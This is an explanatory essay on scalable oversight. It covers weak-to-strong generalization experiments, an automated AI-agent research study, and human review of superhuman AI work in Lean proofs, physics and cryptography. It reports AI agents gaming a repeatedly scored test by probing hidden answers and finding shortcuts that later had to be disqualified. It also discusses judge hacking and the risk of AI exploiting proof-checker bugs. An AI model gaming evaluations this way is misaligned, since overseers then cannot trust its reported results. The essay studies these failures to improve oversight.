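The tests in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* used attackers stronger than the models that made the repairs.

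*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) tested how legible the reasoning of 12 existing models is by giving portions of it to much smaller models and measuring how often they could then reach the right answer. The most accurate of the 12, gpt-oss-120B, came 11th on this measure. Across the 12, more accurate models tended to produce slightly less useful reasoning (a correlation of −0.39). But Kimi K2 Thinking, one of the most accurate models, came first, so a capable model's reasoning can still be useful to a weaker one.

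Roytburg and colleagues then asked small models to judge whether the reasoning was correct. In mathematics, the small models judged more accurately when the reasoning came from models whose reasoning had been more useful to them. On logic puzzles from law school admission tests, they raised fewer false alarms about such reasoning but did not catch more errors. On graduate-level science questions, the benefit disappeared once the researchers accounted for the length of the reasoning. They think this is because checking the science requires facts that the small models do not know and cannot work out from the text. The study is correlational and did not involve human checkers, but it suggests that spelling out every step may not be enough when the checker lacks background knowledge.

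### From school mathematics to superhuman work

Kirchner and colleagues used known correct answers both to train the verifier and to reward the provers, but most superhuman work would lack such answers. They hope that a model trained to be legible on problems with known answers would stay legible on other problems, but they used only one set of problems and did not test this.

In mathematics, proof-checking software can supply labels that do not depend on human judgment. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes verifiers trained on 10,634 ordinary-language proofs, with every step labelled using the proof checker Lean. On four of five benchmarks, they outperformed verifiers trained on human labels. The comparison does not separate the benefit of Lean's labels from that of training on proofs. Few subjects outside mathematics and programming have an exact checker.

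Other researchers use AI models to produce the labels. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) reports using more computation, without human annotation, to check and label proofs that are increasingly hard to verify. In *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) combined agreement among several models with human audits. These methods work on harder problems, but a mistake shared by all the models could end up in the labels, and human audits can catch it only while people understand the proofs.

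The problems in the OpenAI experiment were also easy for people. Only the 45-second limit made the solutions hard to judge, and with a few more minutes most adults could have solved the problems themselves and compared answers. The experiment therefore shows only that training can save time for a checker who already understands the subject.

The size of the capability gap between prover and verifier also affects training. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable and the solutions were poor and hard to read. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out that badly chosen settings caused these results, but they suspect that a verifier can be too weak to check anything, and that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself. There is no known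 way to measure the gap between a human checker and a superhuman system in comparable terms.

Some correct answers may have no short form that a limited checker could verify. A game with a single message from the prover covers only problems in NP, so it offers no general way to show, for example, that no clash-free exam timetable exists. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that letting the verifier ask questions over many rounds extends the range to PSPACE, the same class as debate, but their proof assumes ideal players. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that in practice a person may get even a prescribed check wrong, and an honest model may fail to answer a reasonable question well.

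Other answers may be hard to justify in words. Kirchner and colleagues give the example of recognising a face, which people do easily without being able to explain how. If a superhuman system's judgments were like this, training it to write clearer solutions would give its overseers little to check.

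## Weak-to-strong generalization from a weaker model's labels

Assistants, debate and checkable solutions are all meant to improve the overseer's judgments of a strong model's work. Another approach is to train the strong model on those judgments despite their mistakes, in the hope that it will learn the task without learning the mistakes. If the strong model becomes more accurate than the supervisor whose labels it learned from, researchers call the result weak-to-strong generalization. They often call the supervisor the teacher and the strong model the student.

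### How a student can outperform its teacher

A student can outperform its weaker teacher under two conditions, even though training rewards it for matching the teacher's labels, including the wrong ones. The student must already represent the task well from pretraining, so that the labels only need to indicate which of its abilities to use. The teacher's errors must also be harder to learn than the correct answers.

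Suppose a teacher labels thousands of yes-or-no questions and gets 70% right. If the errors are random, about 70% of the labels are right in any group of similar questions, so a student trained on these labels matches the most of them by answering correctly. It still disagrees with 30% of the labels, but nearly all its answers can be correct.

Now suppose 30% of the questions contain a negation, and the teacher misreads all of them. This teacher is also right 70% of the time. A truthful student would match 70% of the teacher's labels, but a student that learned to answer negated questions backwards would match all of them. Training favours the second student, which is no more accurate than its teacher.

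Most real teachers make both kinds of error. A third teacher might misunderstand one question in ten and also reverse a quarter of all its labels through random slips, which again makes it 70% accurate. A student can average out the slips but not the misunderstanding:

| Teacher's errors | Labels matched by answering truthfully | Most labels any student can match | Accuracy of the student that matches most |
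|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 70% | 70% | 100% |
| Patterned | 70% | 100% | 70% |
| Both | 70% | 75% | 90% |

These figures assume plenty of examples and a student that can recognise the pattern. Burns and colleagues found similar results in a small experiment on science questions. When the student could easily reproduce the teacher's errors, it hardly improved on the teacher. When the researchers flipped true labels at random until the labels were only as accurate as the teacher's, the student did much better than its labels. When they added random errors to the labels of a teacher that the student could copy, the student was about as accurate as the teacher had been before the errors were added.

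### The first experiments with language models

The main experiments by Burns and colleagues at OpenAI used models from the GPT-4 family that had been through pretraining only. The largest had about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest, and the researchers describe the weakest teachers as comparable to GPT-2, a 2019 model. Each experiment had three steps:

1. A small model trained on true labels and became the teacher.
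2. The teacher labelled new examples, and a larger model trained on those labels.
3. A second copy of the larger model trained on true labels, which set the ceiling for the PGR.

The researchers used 22 sets of language questions with two possible answers, chess puzzles in which the model had to find the best first move, and reward modelling (predicting which chatbot replies people had preferred). Students did better than their teachers in almost every case, but how much better varied greatly.

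| Task | PGR with plain training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| Language questions | Above 0.2 even with very weak teachers; often above 0.5 for the largest students | A "confidence loss" raised the median from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 at the widest gap |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest teachers; above 0.4 at some small gaps | Training models of intermediate size in between |
| Reward modelling | About 0.1; hardly ever above 0.2 | Extra training to predict the text of the chats added about 0.1 to 0.2 |

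The reward modelling result matters most for current practice because developers use reward models to train chatbots. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF would probably work poorly on superhuman models without improvements. The chess results are also concerning because, for a given teacher, larger students had a lower PGR.

The confidence loss is a change to what the student tries to minimise during training. Plain training penalises only differences from the teacher's label. The new method adds a penalty for differences from the student's own answer, rounded to a definite yes or no:

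loss = (1 − α) × difference from teacher's label + α × difference from student's own firm answer

The weight α sets how much the student's own answer counts. Suppose the teacher puts the chance of "yes" at 30% and the student puts it at 90%. Plain training pulls the student towards 30%. With α at 0.5, the combined target is halfway between 30% and 100%, or 65%, so the student still answers yes.

The method helps only if the student is usually right when it disagrees with the teacher, because it also reinforces the student's wrong answers. It did slightly worse than plain training for smaller students and reduced accuracy on some tasks.

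Students also trained for too long. When the teacher was much weaker than the student, the student's true accuracy often rose and then fell during its first pass through the examples. Stopping at the peak would have added about 0.15 to the PGR on language questions and 0.05 on reward modelling. As with judge hacking, a developer needs true labels to find the peak.

More encouragingly, larger students copied fewer of the teacher's errors than smaller students did, even though they had more capacity to copy them.

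### What changes when people are the teachers

That encouraging trend may not continue when the teacher is human, because a superhuman model may predict people's mistakes so well that those mistakes amount to systematic errors. This is the first of two disanalogies Burns and colleagues identify.

As an extreme test, the researchers included the teacher's answer in every question, so the student could simply copy it. The average PGR on language questions fell from around 0.2 to 0.002, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. A real superhuman model wouldn't be given its overseer's answers, but the experiment shows how much the original gains depended on the teacher being hard to imitate.

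The second disanalogy is that the pretraining data already contained human answers to questions like those in the tests. The students may therefore have needed only a small hint. With five correctly labelled examples in the prompt and no training, the largest models did about as well on many language tasks as they did after training on true labels.

An experiment with images partly addressed this second disanalogy. The student had been trained on images without any labels, and its teacher was AlexNet, an early image classifier. The teacher classified 56.6% of images correctly, the student trained on its labels 64.2%, and a student trained on true labels 74.9%, which gives a PGR of 0.42. Weak labels can therefore elicit a skill that was never demonstrated in the student's earlier training data. However, classifying images is an ordinary human skill, and people had defined the categories.

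An overseer could also avoid flawed labels by training the student only on examples easy enough to label correctly. Burns and colleagues tried this with chess and found that models trained on easy puzzles improved on average, but did no better on the hardest puzzles than before training, and sometimes slightly worse.

### Conditions for the effect

Mathematical work gives more precise versions of the two conditions. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, link the student's gain to how much it disagrees with its teacher. For tasks where the answer is a number, and if the student is able to represent the truth, their result has roughly this form:

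student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement between student and teacher

If the teacher's error is 0.30 and the student's disagreement with the teacher is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20. This could be useful because researchers can measure disagreement without knowing the true answers. But they would have to trust that the student can represent the truth, and a student could also disagree with its teacher because it misunderstood the task.

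Random and patterned errors correspond to what statisticians call variance and bias. Variance comes from chance features of a limited training sample, while bias remains however much data the teacher is trained on. In the simplified models studied in *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026), a student's error can always shrink faster than its teacher's if the teacher's error is mostly variance. Reducing bias requires further conditions on the data, the models' sizes and the training.

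Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, find that the student's gain over its teacher can be large in simple networks where only the final layer learns. In the best case, the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's, so reducing the teacher's error to a tenth reduces the student's to a hundredth. Under other conditions, the student does not improve on the teacher, depending partly on when training stops.

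Some of these mechanisms do not require the student to know anything in advance. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) considers a student with the same capacity as its teacher. If the teacher labels only a limited number of examples, the student has too little information to reproduce the teacher exactly, so it can differ from the teacher in useful ways.

Prior knowledge matters more in models closer to real ones. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, show that a student can learn the easy features of a task from its teacher and use its own pretraining for features too hard for the teacher. Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, assume that pretraining has narrowed the student's search for the right feature but hasn't identified it. They prove that a small network can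 then find the feature from the teacher's labels, with accuracy limited by the teacher's errors. In their model, the student also keeps its other abilities, which ordinary training on true labels can damage.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested the role of pretraining directly. They trained 154 saved versions of the language model Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, each from a different point in pretraining. Every version learned from the labels of a smaller model (about one billion parameters) that judged which replies were more helpful or more harmless.

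Students from early in pretraining did worse than their teachers, while those from later in pretraining did better, until accuracy levelled off and fluctuated. The researchers' theory predicts a similar pattern within a single training run, in which the student improves until the teacher's systematic errors limit it. In their simulations, students trained for much longer slowly fell back towards the teacher's level.

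Yao and colleagues also found that weak-to-strong training worked better when a linear classifier could predict the right answer from the model's internal activity. This is less informative than it sounds, because each student was itself a linear classifier added to an otherwise unchanged model. The experiment covered only reward modelling with students of about seven billion parameters, so it does not show when the effect would appear in other tasks or larger models.

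A teacher may also know things that the student doesn't. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, trained 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks. These were the average accuracies:

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Teacher | 79.2% |
| Student after training on the teacher's labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on true labels | 86.3% |

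The student gained more on tasks where its errors had overlapped less with the teacher's (a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain). Much of this correlation came from differences in the two models' initial accuracy. After the researchers adjusted for those differences, it shrank to −0.35 but remained significant.

Goel and colleagues also looked at questions that the teacher got right and the student trained on true labels got wrong. The student trained on the teacher's labels answered 42.2% of these correctly, which they attribute to knowledge passed on by the teacher. Some of those answers could have been lucky guesses, since the questions had only two options. If they are right, a teacher with different knowledge is more useful than a slightly weaker copy of the student. But in a comparison of 130 models, the mistakes of the more capable models were more alike.

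### Teachers labelling unfamiliar material

In most of these experiments, the teacher labels the same kind of data it was trained on, but an overseer of a superhuman system would often have to judge unfamiliar work. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, a 2025 paper presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues tested this case by training teachers on one kind of data and having them label another.

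They began with AlexNet and photographs altered by blurring, noise and other distortions. For 11 of 19 kinds of distortion, the student did worse than its teacher. They then tried three collections of images in which the setting had changed:

| Images | Teacher | Student | Student trained on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs, no change | 54.9% | 66.8% | 74.5% |
| Wildlife, from cameras in new locations | 43.8% | 46.8% | 94.8% |
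| Tissue samples from a different hospital | 66.9% | 67.8% | 97.9% |
| Satellite images from a different period | 26.2% | 25.7% | 59.7% |

The average PGR for the three changed settings was 0.018, compared with about 0.61 for ordinary photographs. The students could have learned these tasks, because they did far better with true labels, but training on the teacher's labels did not bring out that ability.

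The effect persisted in the text experiments. The PGR was 0.11 to 0.50 when teachers labelled product reviews by new reviewers, and 0.22 when a teacher trained to recognise helpful replies had to pick the more harmless ones. It was about 0.18 in a test that moved from Indian to American medical exams, but the smaller of two students beat its teacher by only 0.3 percentage points, because the teacher and the ceiling were less than two points apart. The text experiments also used more training examples in the changed setting than in the familiar one, so they don't isolate the loss caused by the change itself.

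Jeon and colleagues proposed using several teachers and having the student learn how much weight to give each one. The student first trains only on examples where all the teachers agree, then adjusts the teachers' weights as training continues. It usually gave the most weight to the best teacher, without any true labels. With three teachers, this raised the average PGR on the changed images to 0.16, which still left more than four-fifths of the gap.

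As with panels of judges, mistakes that all the teachers share would remain. The main experiments used teachers that differed only in the random starting point of their training, and Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that this may not represent the variety among human experts.

### Nine AI agents look for better methods

In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues in which AI agents searched for better ways to train a student model on a weaker teacher model's labels. Both models were small and made by Alibaba. The teacher, Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, had half a billion parameters, and the student, Qwen3-4B-Base, had four billion. The main task was to say which of two chatbot replies was better.

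Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods. These included training on all the teacher's labels and training only on those it was confident about. The other two tried to use the student's abilities in different ways:

- **Unsupervised elicitation** draws answers out of the strong model without relying on the teacher's labels, for example by starting from the model's own untrained predictions.
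- **Critic training** rewards the strong model for writing critiques that help the weak teacher judge better. It improves the teacher's verdicts, as the assistants and debaters in earlier experiments did.

The researchers' best PGR was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five more days and reached 0.97. The agents had the researchers' code for the existing methods, ran their own experiments, and shared results through a forum. They worked for 800 hours in total, which cost about $18,000, or about $22 an hour. They also spent much more time on the problem than two people working eight hours a day for a week, who would have put in 112 hours.

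Each agent began with a different broad suggestion, such as using the student's internal activity or changing which examples the student trained on. When the agents started without these suggestions, they soon settled on similar ideas and reached almost three times the researchers' score. They did worse when given a fixed workflow.

One of the agents' methods, which scored 0.93, shows that such a method may need little information from the teacher. It first searches the student's internal activity, without using any labels, for a pattern that separates better replies from worse ones. This search can divide the replies into two groups but can't identify which group is better, so the method chooses the interpretation that agrees with most of the teacher's labels. It then trains the student mainly on examples where the pattern and the teacher agree.

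A final stage rewards the student for being confident and consistent. If the student gives reply A a 90% chance of being better, it should give reply B about a 10% chance when the two appear in the opposite order. The method measures this as

consistency = 1 − |p(A better) − (1 − p(B better))|

where the two probabilities come from the two orders. If they are 0.9 and 0.2, the consistency is 0.9. A student that simply prefers whichever reply comes first might give 0.9 and 0.8, for a consistency of 0.3.

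However, a student can be consistent without being accurate, for example by always preferring the longer reply. The method depends on the clearest distinction in the student's internal activity being between better and worse replies, and on the teacher being right often enough to reveal when it is something else.

### Unlimited scoring and shortcuts

The agents never saw the correct answers to the test questions, but they could submit predictions and receive a PGR score as often as they liked, so the 0.97 is less reliable than a score from a single final test. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their test set was effectively a validation set, which researchers use to choose among methods.

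Suppose, for illustration, that the teacher's accuracy is 65%, the ceiling is 80%, and luck typically moves a score by one point. If an agent submits 100 equally good versions of a method, the best score will be about 2.5 points too high, which would add 0.17 to the PGR. Luck of this size could explain why the PGR came so close to 1, but not the whole rise from 0.23 to 0.97.

One agent trained a model from many random starting points, kept the version that scored best, used it to train the next generation, and repeated the process. Some agents also worked out the correct answers to the five questions they were least sure about by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose.

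On the other two sets of tasks, judging solutions to mathematics problems and computer programs, agents found ways to score well without using either the teacher's labels or the student's knowledge:

- In mathematics, the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so one agent had the student always choose it.
- In programming, an agent ran the programs on tests to see whether they worked.
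- An agent also grouped programs by which model had probably written them, then worked out which groups contained more correct ones.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a news post about the study, says the team detected these hacks and disqualified the entries. The researchers had not predicted any of the hacks, and the agents found new ones after each fix. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours of work. Harder test questions did not expose the shortcuts, because the same patterns held in those questions.

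Wen and colleagues had the agents search on the chat task because it offered fewer shortcuts, and held out mathematics and programming to test the results. The transfer to those tasks is therefore better evidence than the 0.97.

### Transfer to other tasks and to a production model

The agents' best method reached a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in programming, about twice the researchers' best programming score. A second method reached 0.75 in mathematics but made results worse in programming. It relied heavily on the student's predictions before training, which were much less accurate for code.

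The researchers allowed changes to the methods' settings for each new task, but not to the methods themselves. The transfer scores may therefore be somewhat higher than an overseer would get on a task with no known answers, where nobody could tell which settings worked best.

Anthropic also tried one of the methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, using its production training system and data about which replies people found helpful. Accuracy rose by 0.5 percentage points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's news post describes the method tested as the agents' most effective, but according to the research report, it was a different method, which had scored 0.78 on the chat task.

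That method treats the teacher's label as fallible evidence of the correct answer. It gets the untrained student's own predictions in several ways, estimates how often the teacher is wrong on each kind of example, and combines the two using Bayes' rule. The student trains on the corrected labels, and the method then uses the trained student's predictions to correct the labels again.

Suppose the student gives reply A an 80% chance of being better, while the teacher picks B and is right 60% of the time on such examples. The combined chance that A is better is

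(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.73

so the method changes the label to A. If the student had given A only 52%, the result would be 0.42, and the teacher's label would stand. Something like the second case seems to have happened with Sonnet 4. Its base model had such weak preferences between replies that the method had little basis for correcting the labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they drew out those preferences poorly, since they asked only for a one-word choice and did not let the model reason first.

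The trial therefore provides little evidence on whether the method that reached 0.97 would work at that scale. But it shows how much the approach depends on eliciting the strong model's knowledge, which is the problem weak-to-strong training is meant to solve.

### What a PGR of 0.97 means

With the invented accuracies above, 65% for the teacher and 80% for the ceiling, a PGR of 0.97 would mean that the student was right 79.6% of the time, not 97%. The student came very close to what the same small model could learn from true labels, but that ceiling may be well below the accuracy of a careful person.

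The ceiling may also be too low for some of the methods. The method that scored 0.93 combines the predictions of 16 trained copies of the student, which often raises accuracy regardless of the labels used to train them. A fair ceiling for this method would be the performance of 16 combined copies trained on true labels.

Every task in the three sets had only two possible answers, which makes the teacher's job easier. Once a method has divided the examples into two groups, the teacher only has to show which group is which. A teacher that is right 55% of the time will almost always get this right with 1,000 examples, if its errors are unrelated to the division. There is no such division to find when a model writes a research plan, because there are countless possible plans and many ways for one to be bad.

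However, reward models choose between two replies, and a good reward model can guide training on open-ended work. An accurate classifier could therefore be valuable even if it can't write anything itself. The remaining danger is judge hacking. Burns and colleagues did not settle whether a reward model trained on weak labels would withstand it, and the automated study measured accuracy only on fixed examples.

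The gap between the two models was also modest. The student was from a newer generation and had eight times as many parameters as the teacher, whereas Burns and colleagues studied compute gaps of up to about ten-million-fold. People had labeled the preferences in the chat data, so the student was recovering judgments that humans could already make. The two disanalogies from 2023 also apply here, because the teacher made the errors of a small model and the student had learned from human writing.

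## Oversight in practice where AI already outperforms its checkers

The experiments so far used tasks whose answers somebody knew. In parts of mathematics, cryptography and programming, AI systems now produce work that has no answer key and that the people checking it could not have produced or do not have time to read. If reviewers find a fault, they show that this kind of review can catch that kind of fault, but if they find nothing, the work may be sound or the review may be weak. Nobody planted errors in the work and counted how many the reviewers missed, so these cases can show which questions reviewers managed to settle, but not how often such reviews go wrong.

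### How a proof assistant checks a proof

Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Software called a proof assistant does this checking, and Lean is the most popular among mathematicians.

To prove a theorem in Lean, a person or an AI writes the theorem's statement in Lean's language and then a proof of it. Lean turns the proof into elementary steps, and a small part of the program, the kernel, checks that each step obeys the rules. According to lecture notes from MIT, the kernel is the only component people have to trust, and everything else, including code from a language model, counts as "untrusted search".

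Trained models persuaded human and AI judges with confident language or longer arguments, but neither works on the kernel, which rejects any proof with an invalid step. People can also accept the result without following the argument. Mathematicians relied on this before AI could write such proofs. When Peter Scholze had "some small lingering doubts" about one of his own proofs, Johan Commelin led a team that formalized it in Lean. According to a presentation by Lean (2026), the team verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it, making only minor corrections.

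AI has greatly increased the size of formal proofs. Hales puts the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, at about 20 years of human work and 500,000 lines. In 2026 Anthropic's AI wrote a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, describes what happened when Anthropic asked its author to look at the code. The author's computer ran out of memory, and he or she declined to make any claim until the code compiled. Anthropic then lent the author a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, which was enough. For very large proofs, an outsider may need the developer's help even to run the check.

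The kernel can also have bugs. The Xena post mentions a recent soundness bug in Lean, which is a flaw that can let a false statement pass, and the worry that AI systems will exploit such flaws. This would be judge hacking with a program as the judge. One defence is to run the proof through separately written checkers, because a false proof would then pass only if they all had the same flaw. Anthropic used two such checkers for the Fermat proof and reports that the proof relies on only three standard axioms. Reviewers need to know the axioms because a proof could include what it claims to prove among them.

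### Checking that the theorem is the right one

Lean cannot tell whether a formal statement says what its author meant. The Xena post gives this attempt at Fermat's Last Theorem:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

The statement looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so no proof of it would compile.

A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous. Suppose someone fixed the mistake by requiring positive numbers, but also added the condition that c is smaller than a. The equation could then never hold, because cⁿ would be smaller than aⁿ. Lean would accept a very short proof, and its author could truthfully say that Lean had checked it, even though the proof would have almost nothing to do with Fermat's theorem.

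Long statements are harder to check. The AI company Axiom formalised the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The file with the statement draws on over 250,000 lines of AI-written code, but someone checking the statement needs to read only the about 5,600 lines that contain the relevant definitions. Even so, the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully.

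According to the post, the strongest evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem. If a definition had left out a group, for example, the list would be incomplete and the theorem false. The proof does not rule out every error, because a definition that let in too many groups could leave the theorem true but weaker.

Sometimes the theorem formalized in Lean is openly different from the paper's main theorem. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and Lean code accompanied 290 of the theorems. For about 38 of these, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper's main result is Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily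 assume that the code covered the main result.

By mid-November, three papers had been retracted because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code. This is weak evidence that formal checking helps. The papers with and without code are not fairly comparable, because OpenAI did not choose at random which papers to formalise, and the retractions reflect only errors that somebody has found.

### The Yang–Mills review

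In October 2026, OpenAI announced a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory exists in four dimensions. The theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, and physicists had used it for decades without a proof that it was mathematically well defined. Five outside experts reviewed the proof, and Douglas, Gross and colleagues gave their conclusions on 25 November in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026).

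The written proof runs to 1,147 pages (Lausson, 2026, *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*). The committee started with the Lean version. In early November, Douglas and colleagues described their task as checking that the Lean version's definitions and problem statement matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and that it agreed with the written proof. They left the computer to check whether the steps were valid.

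By the end of the month, Douglas and colleagues concluded that the hard question for such a problem is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". The theorem OpenAI offered as the test of its claim was at first slightly too weak, because it did not establish that the theory constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them.

In this case, people successfully oversaw work that specialists had failed to produce for decades. They could do so because the proof, which was beyond human ability to find, could be checked mechanically, and because the gap they found concerned what counts as Yang–Mills theory, on which they were experts. One success does not show how often such a committee would miss a gap. The review also took five leading specialists about a month, and few of the 722 papers in OpenAI's October release are likely to get the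 same attention.

The committee also complained that the submission did not properly credit the earlier work its construction builds on. Inadequate credit is unfair to the people who did that work, and it makes reviewing harder because it hides which parts are new. Lean could not have detected this problem because it only checks whether the proof is valid, so someone who knows the literature has to find it.

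Other scientists criticised the committee for withholding the proof during the review. Douglas and colleagues now favour a short, fixed delay, so that a result appears with an explanation of what it does and does not establish. They think physicists as a whole should decide this policy, and until then they will not withhold anything. They released the rest of OpenAI's material on the same day, marked as unassessed.

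### A checked attack and its practical consequences

People can have a valid proof of the intended theorem and still be unsure what to do about it. In November 2026, Anthropic published AI-discovered results on lattice cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers. Lattice cryptography relies on the difficulty of certain problems about regular grids of points, called lattices, in a very large number of dimensions. Basis Desk's *Anthropic Lattice Cryptanalysis* (2026) reports that Lean verified the results.

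The main result is a quantum algorithm for certain problems about module lattices, the structured kind that several US standards use. It runs in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), some of whose members had received the results two weeks earlier, explained that the algorithm does not break the standards. According to its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the attack needs a large quantum computer and, against the current standards, vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which are themselves far beyond practical reach.

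An attack can be a great improvement in theory and useless in practice because its advantage may appear only at enormous sizes. Two invented attacks show how:

| Problem size n | Old attack: 2^(n/4) steps | New attack: 2^((log₂ n)³) steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 2^256 | 2^1,000 |
| 65,536 | 2^16,384 | 2^4,096 |

The new attack is far slower than the old one at the smaller size and far faster at the larger size, though nobody could carry out either attack. The result matters in practice for larger keys. CIRG explains that if engineers scaled up the standards in a certain way, security against quantum attacks would rise much more slowly than cryptographers had believed.

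Lean can confirm the theorem about the algorithm. Specialists have to calculate the resources it would need against the current standards, and others can repeat the calculation. CIRG forecasts that someone will soon improve the attack, but leaves open whether improvements would reduce the resources needed to break real systems. Its advice depends on weighing several risks. It recommends continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, because a quantum computer could break existing systems with far fewer resources than the new attack requires. It also recommends developing standards based on more varied designs, in case one approach fails.

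Ryan (2026), writing for the security firm Trail of Bits in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, reached the same main conclusion, that the new algorithms do not break lattice-based cryptography. Agreement among specialists is reassuring, but they could all overlook the same improvement to the attack.

Anthropic also said it had found no better attacks on mainstream lattice systems using ordinary computers. A proof checker can verify a proof that an attack works, but it could not confirm this statement because an unsuccessful search produces no such proof. Outsiders have to rely on the company's account of what its models tried and found.

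### Physics problems with faulty answer keys

Theoretical physics often has no equivalent of Lean, so reviewers compare a model's answer with a human's. Suvrat Raju and other physicists built a test from 50 unpublished research calculations, each about a day's work for a leading specialist. Kagan-Kans (2026) recounts in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra matched nearly 90% of the human answers. When the researchers gave it the human solutions to the remaining problems and asked where it had gone wrong, Astra instead pointed out subtle errors in those solutions. After corrections, Astra scored 49 out of 50, so roughly one in ten of the original human answers had been wrong.

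The physicists could recognise their errors once Astra had pointed them out, which is how a critic is supposed to help a judge. But this procedure covered only the problems on which Astra and the answer key disagreed, so a wrong answer that appeared in both would still have been marked correct.

Other physics tests have had similar faults. *Is Physics Dead?* (Sous, 2026) describes an audit in which Yale physics faculty and graduate researchers re-graded leading benchmarks. They found broken evaluations, and models that had seemed to score far below the maximum were actually close to it. This is a problem for oversight research more generally, because its experiments need ground truth. Once a model is better than the people who wrote the answer key, its apparent errors may be mistakes in the key.

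### Judging research proposals

When people disagree about which of two research proposals is better, there may be no specific error that settles the question. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on this kind of judgment using 92 expert-labeled pairs of AI safety proposals. The best model agreed with the label on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for people.

The model scored 60%, which closes 37% of the gap between guessing (50%) and the human estimate. This may overstate its ability. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so 60% is not clearly better than guessing.

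In November 2026, Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. A score slightly below 50% would not mean that a model tends to pick bad proposals, because random guessing produces a score below 50% about half the time. However, the rerun gives no sign that models' rapid progress in mathematics and physics has carried over to judging research.

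Low agreement does not prove that the models are worse judges. When Astra disagreed with the physicists, it could show them a mistake that they then recognised. When a model disagrees with an expert about a proposal, the expert has to weigh its reasons using the same judgment that produced the label. *TASTE* therefore cannot identify a model with better judgment than the experts, because its score could be the same as a mediocre model's. An organisation that handed the review of safety research to current models would have little evidence that the models could do it.

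### What a mechanical check leaves to people

In these cases, people oversaw AI most successfully when a machine could settle part of the question:

| Work | What a mechanical check can settle | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | Whether every step is valid | Whether the statement is the intended one; who deserves credit |
| Attack on a cryptographic system | Whether the theorem about the attack is true | Its practical cost, likely improvements and what users should do |
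| Computer program | Whether it compiles and passes given tests | Whether the tests cover what matters |
| Physics calculation | Often only whether two answers match | Which answer is right when they differ |
| Research proposal | Almost nothing | Whether the research is worth doing |

The mechanical check helped most when it left people with a question they understood well, as in the Yang–Mills case. A proof assistant will not resolve the remaining question if it is also beyond the reviewers.

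A few prominent cases cannot establish how general this pattern is, especially since the most famous results attract the best reviewers. A plausible explanation for the pattern is that the mechanical checks people use to oversee an AI can also serve as rewards in training it. This may help explain why models are so far ahead of people in mathematics in particular. For research judgment, developers and overseers both lack a reliable check.

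### AI reviewers for AI-written code

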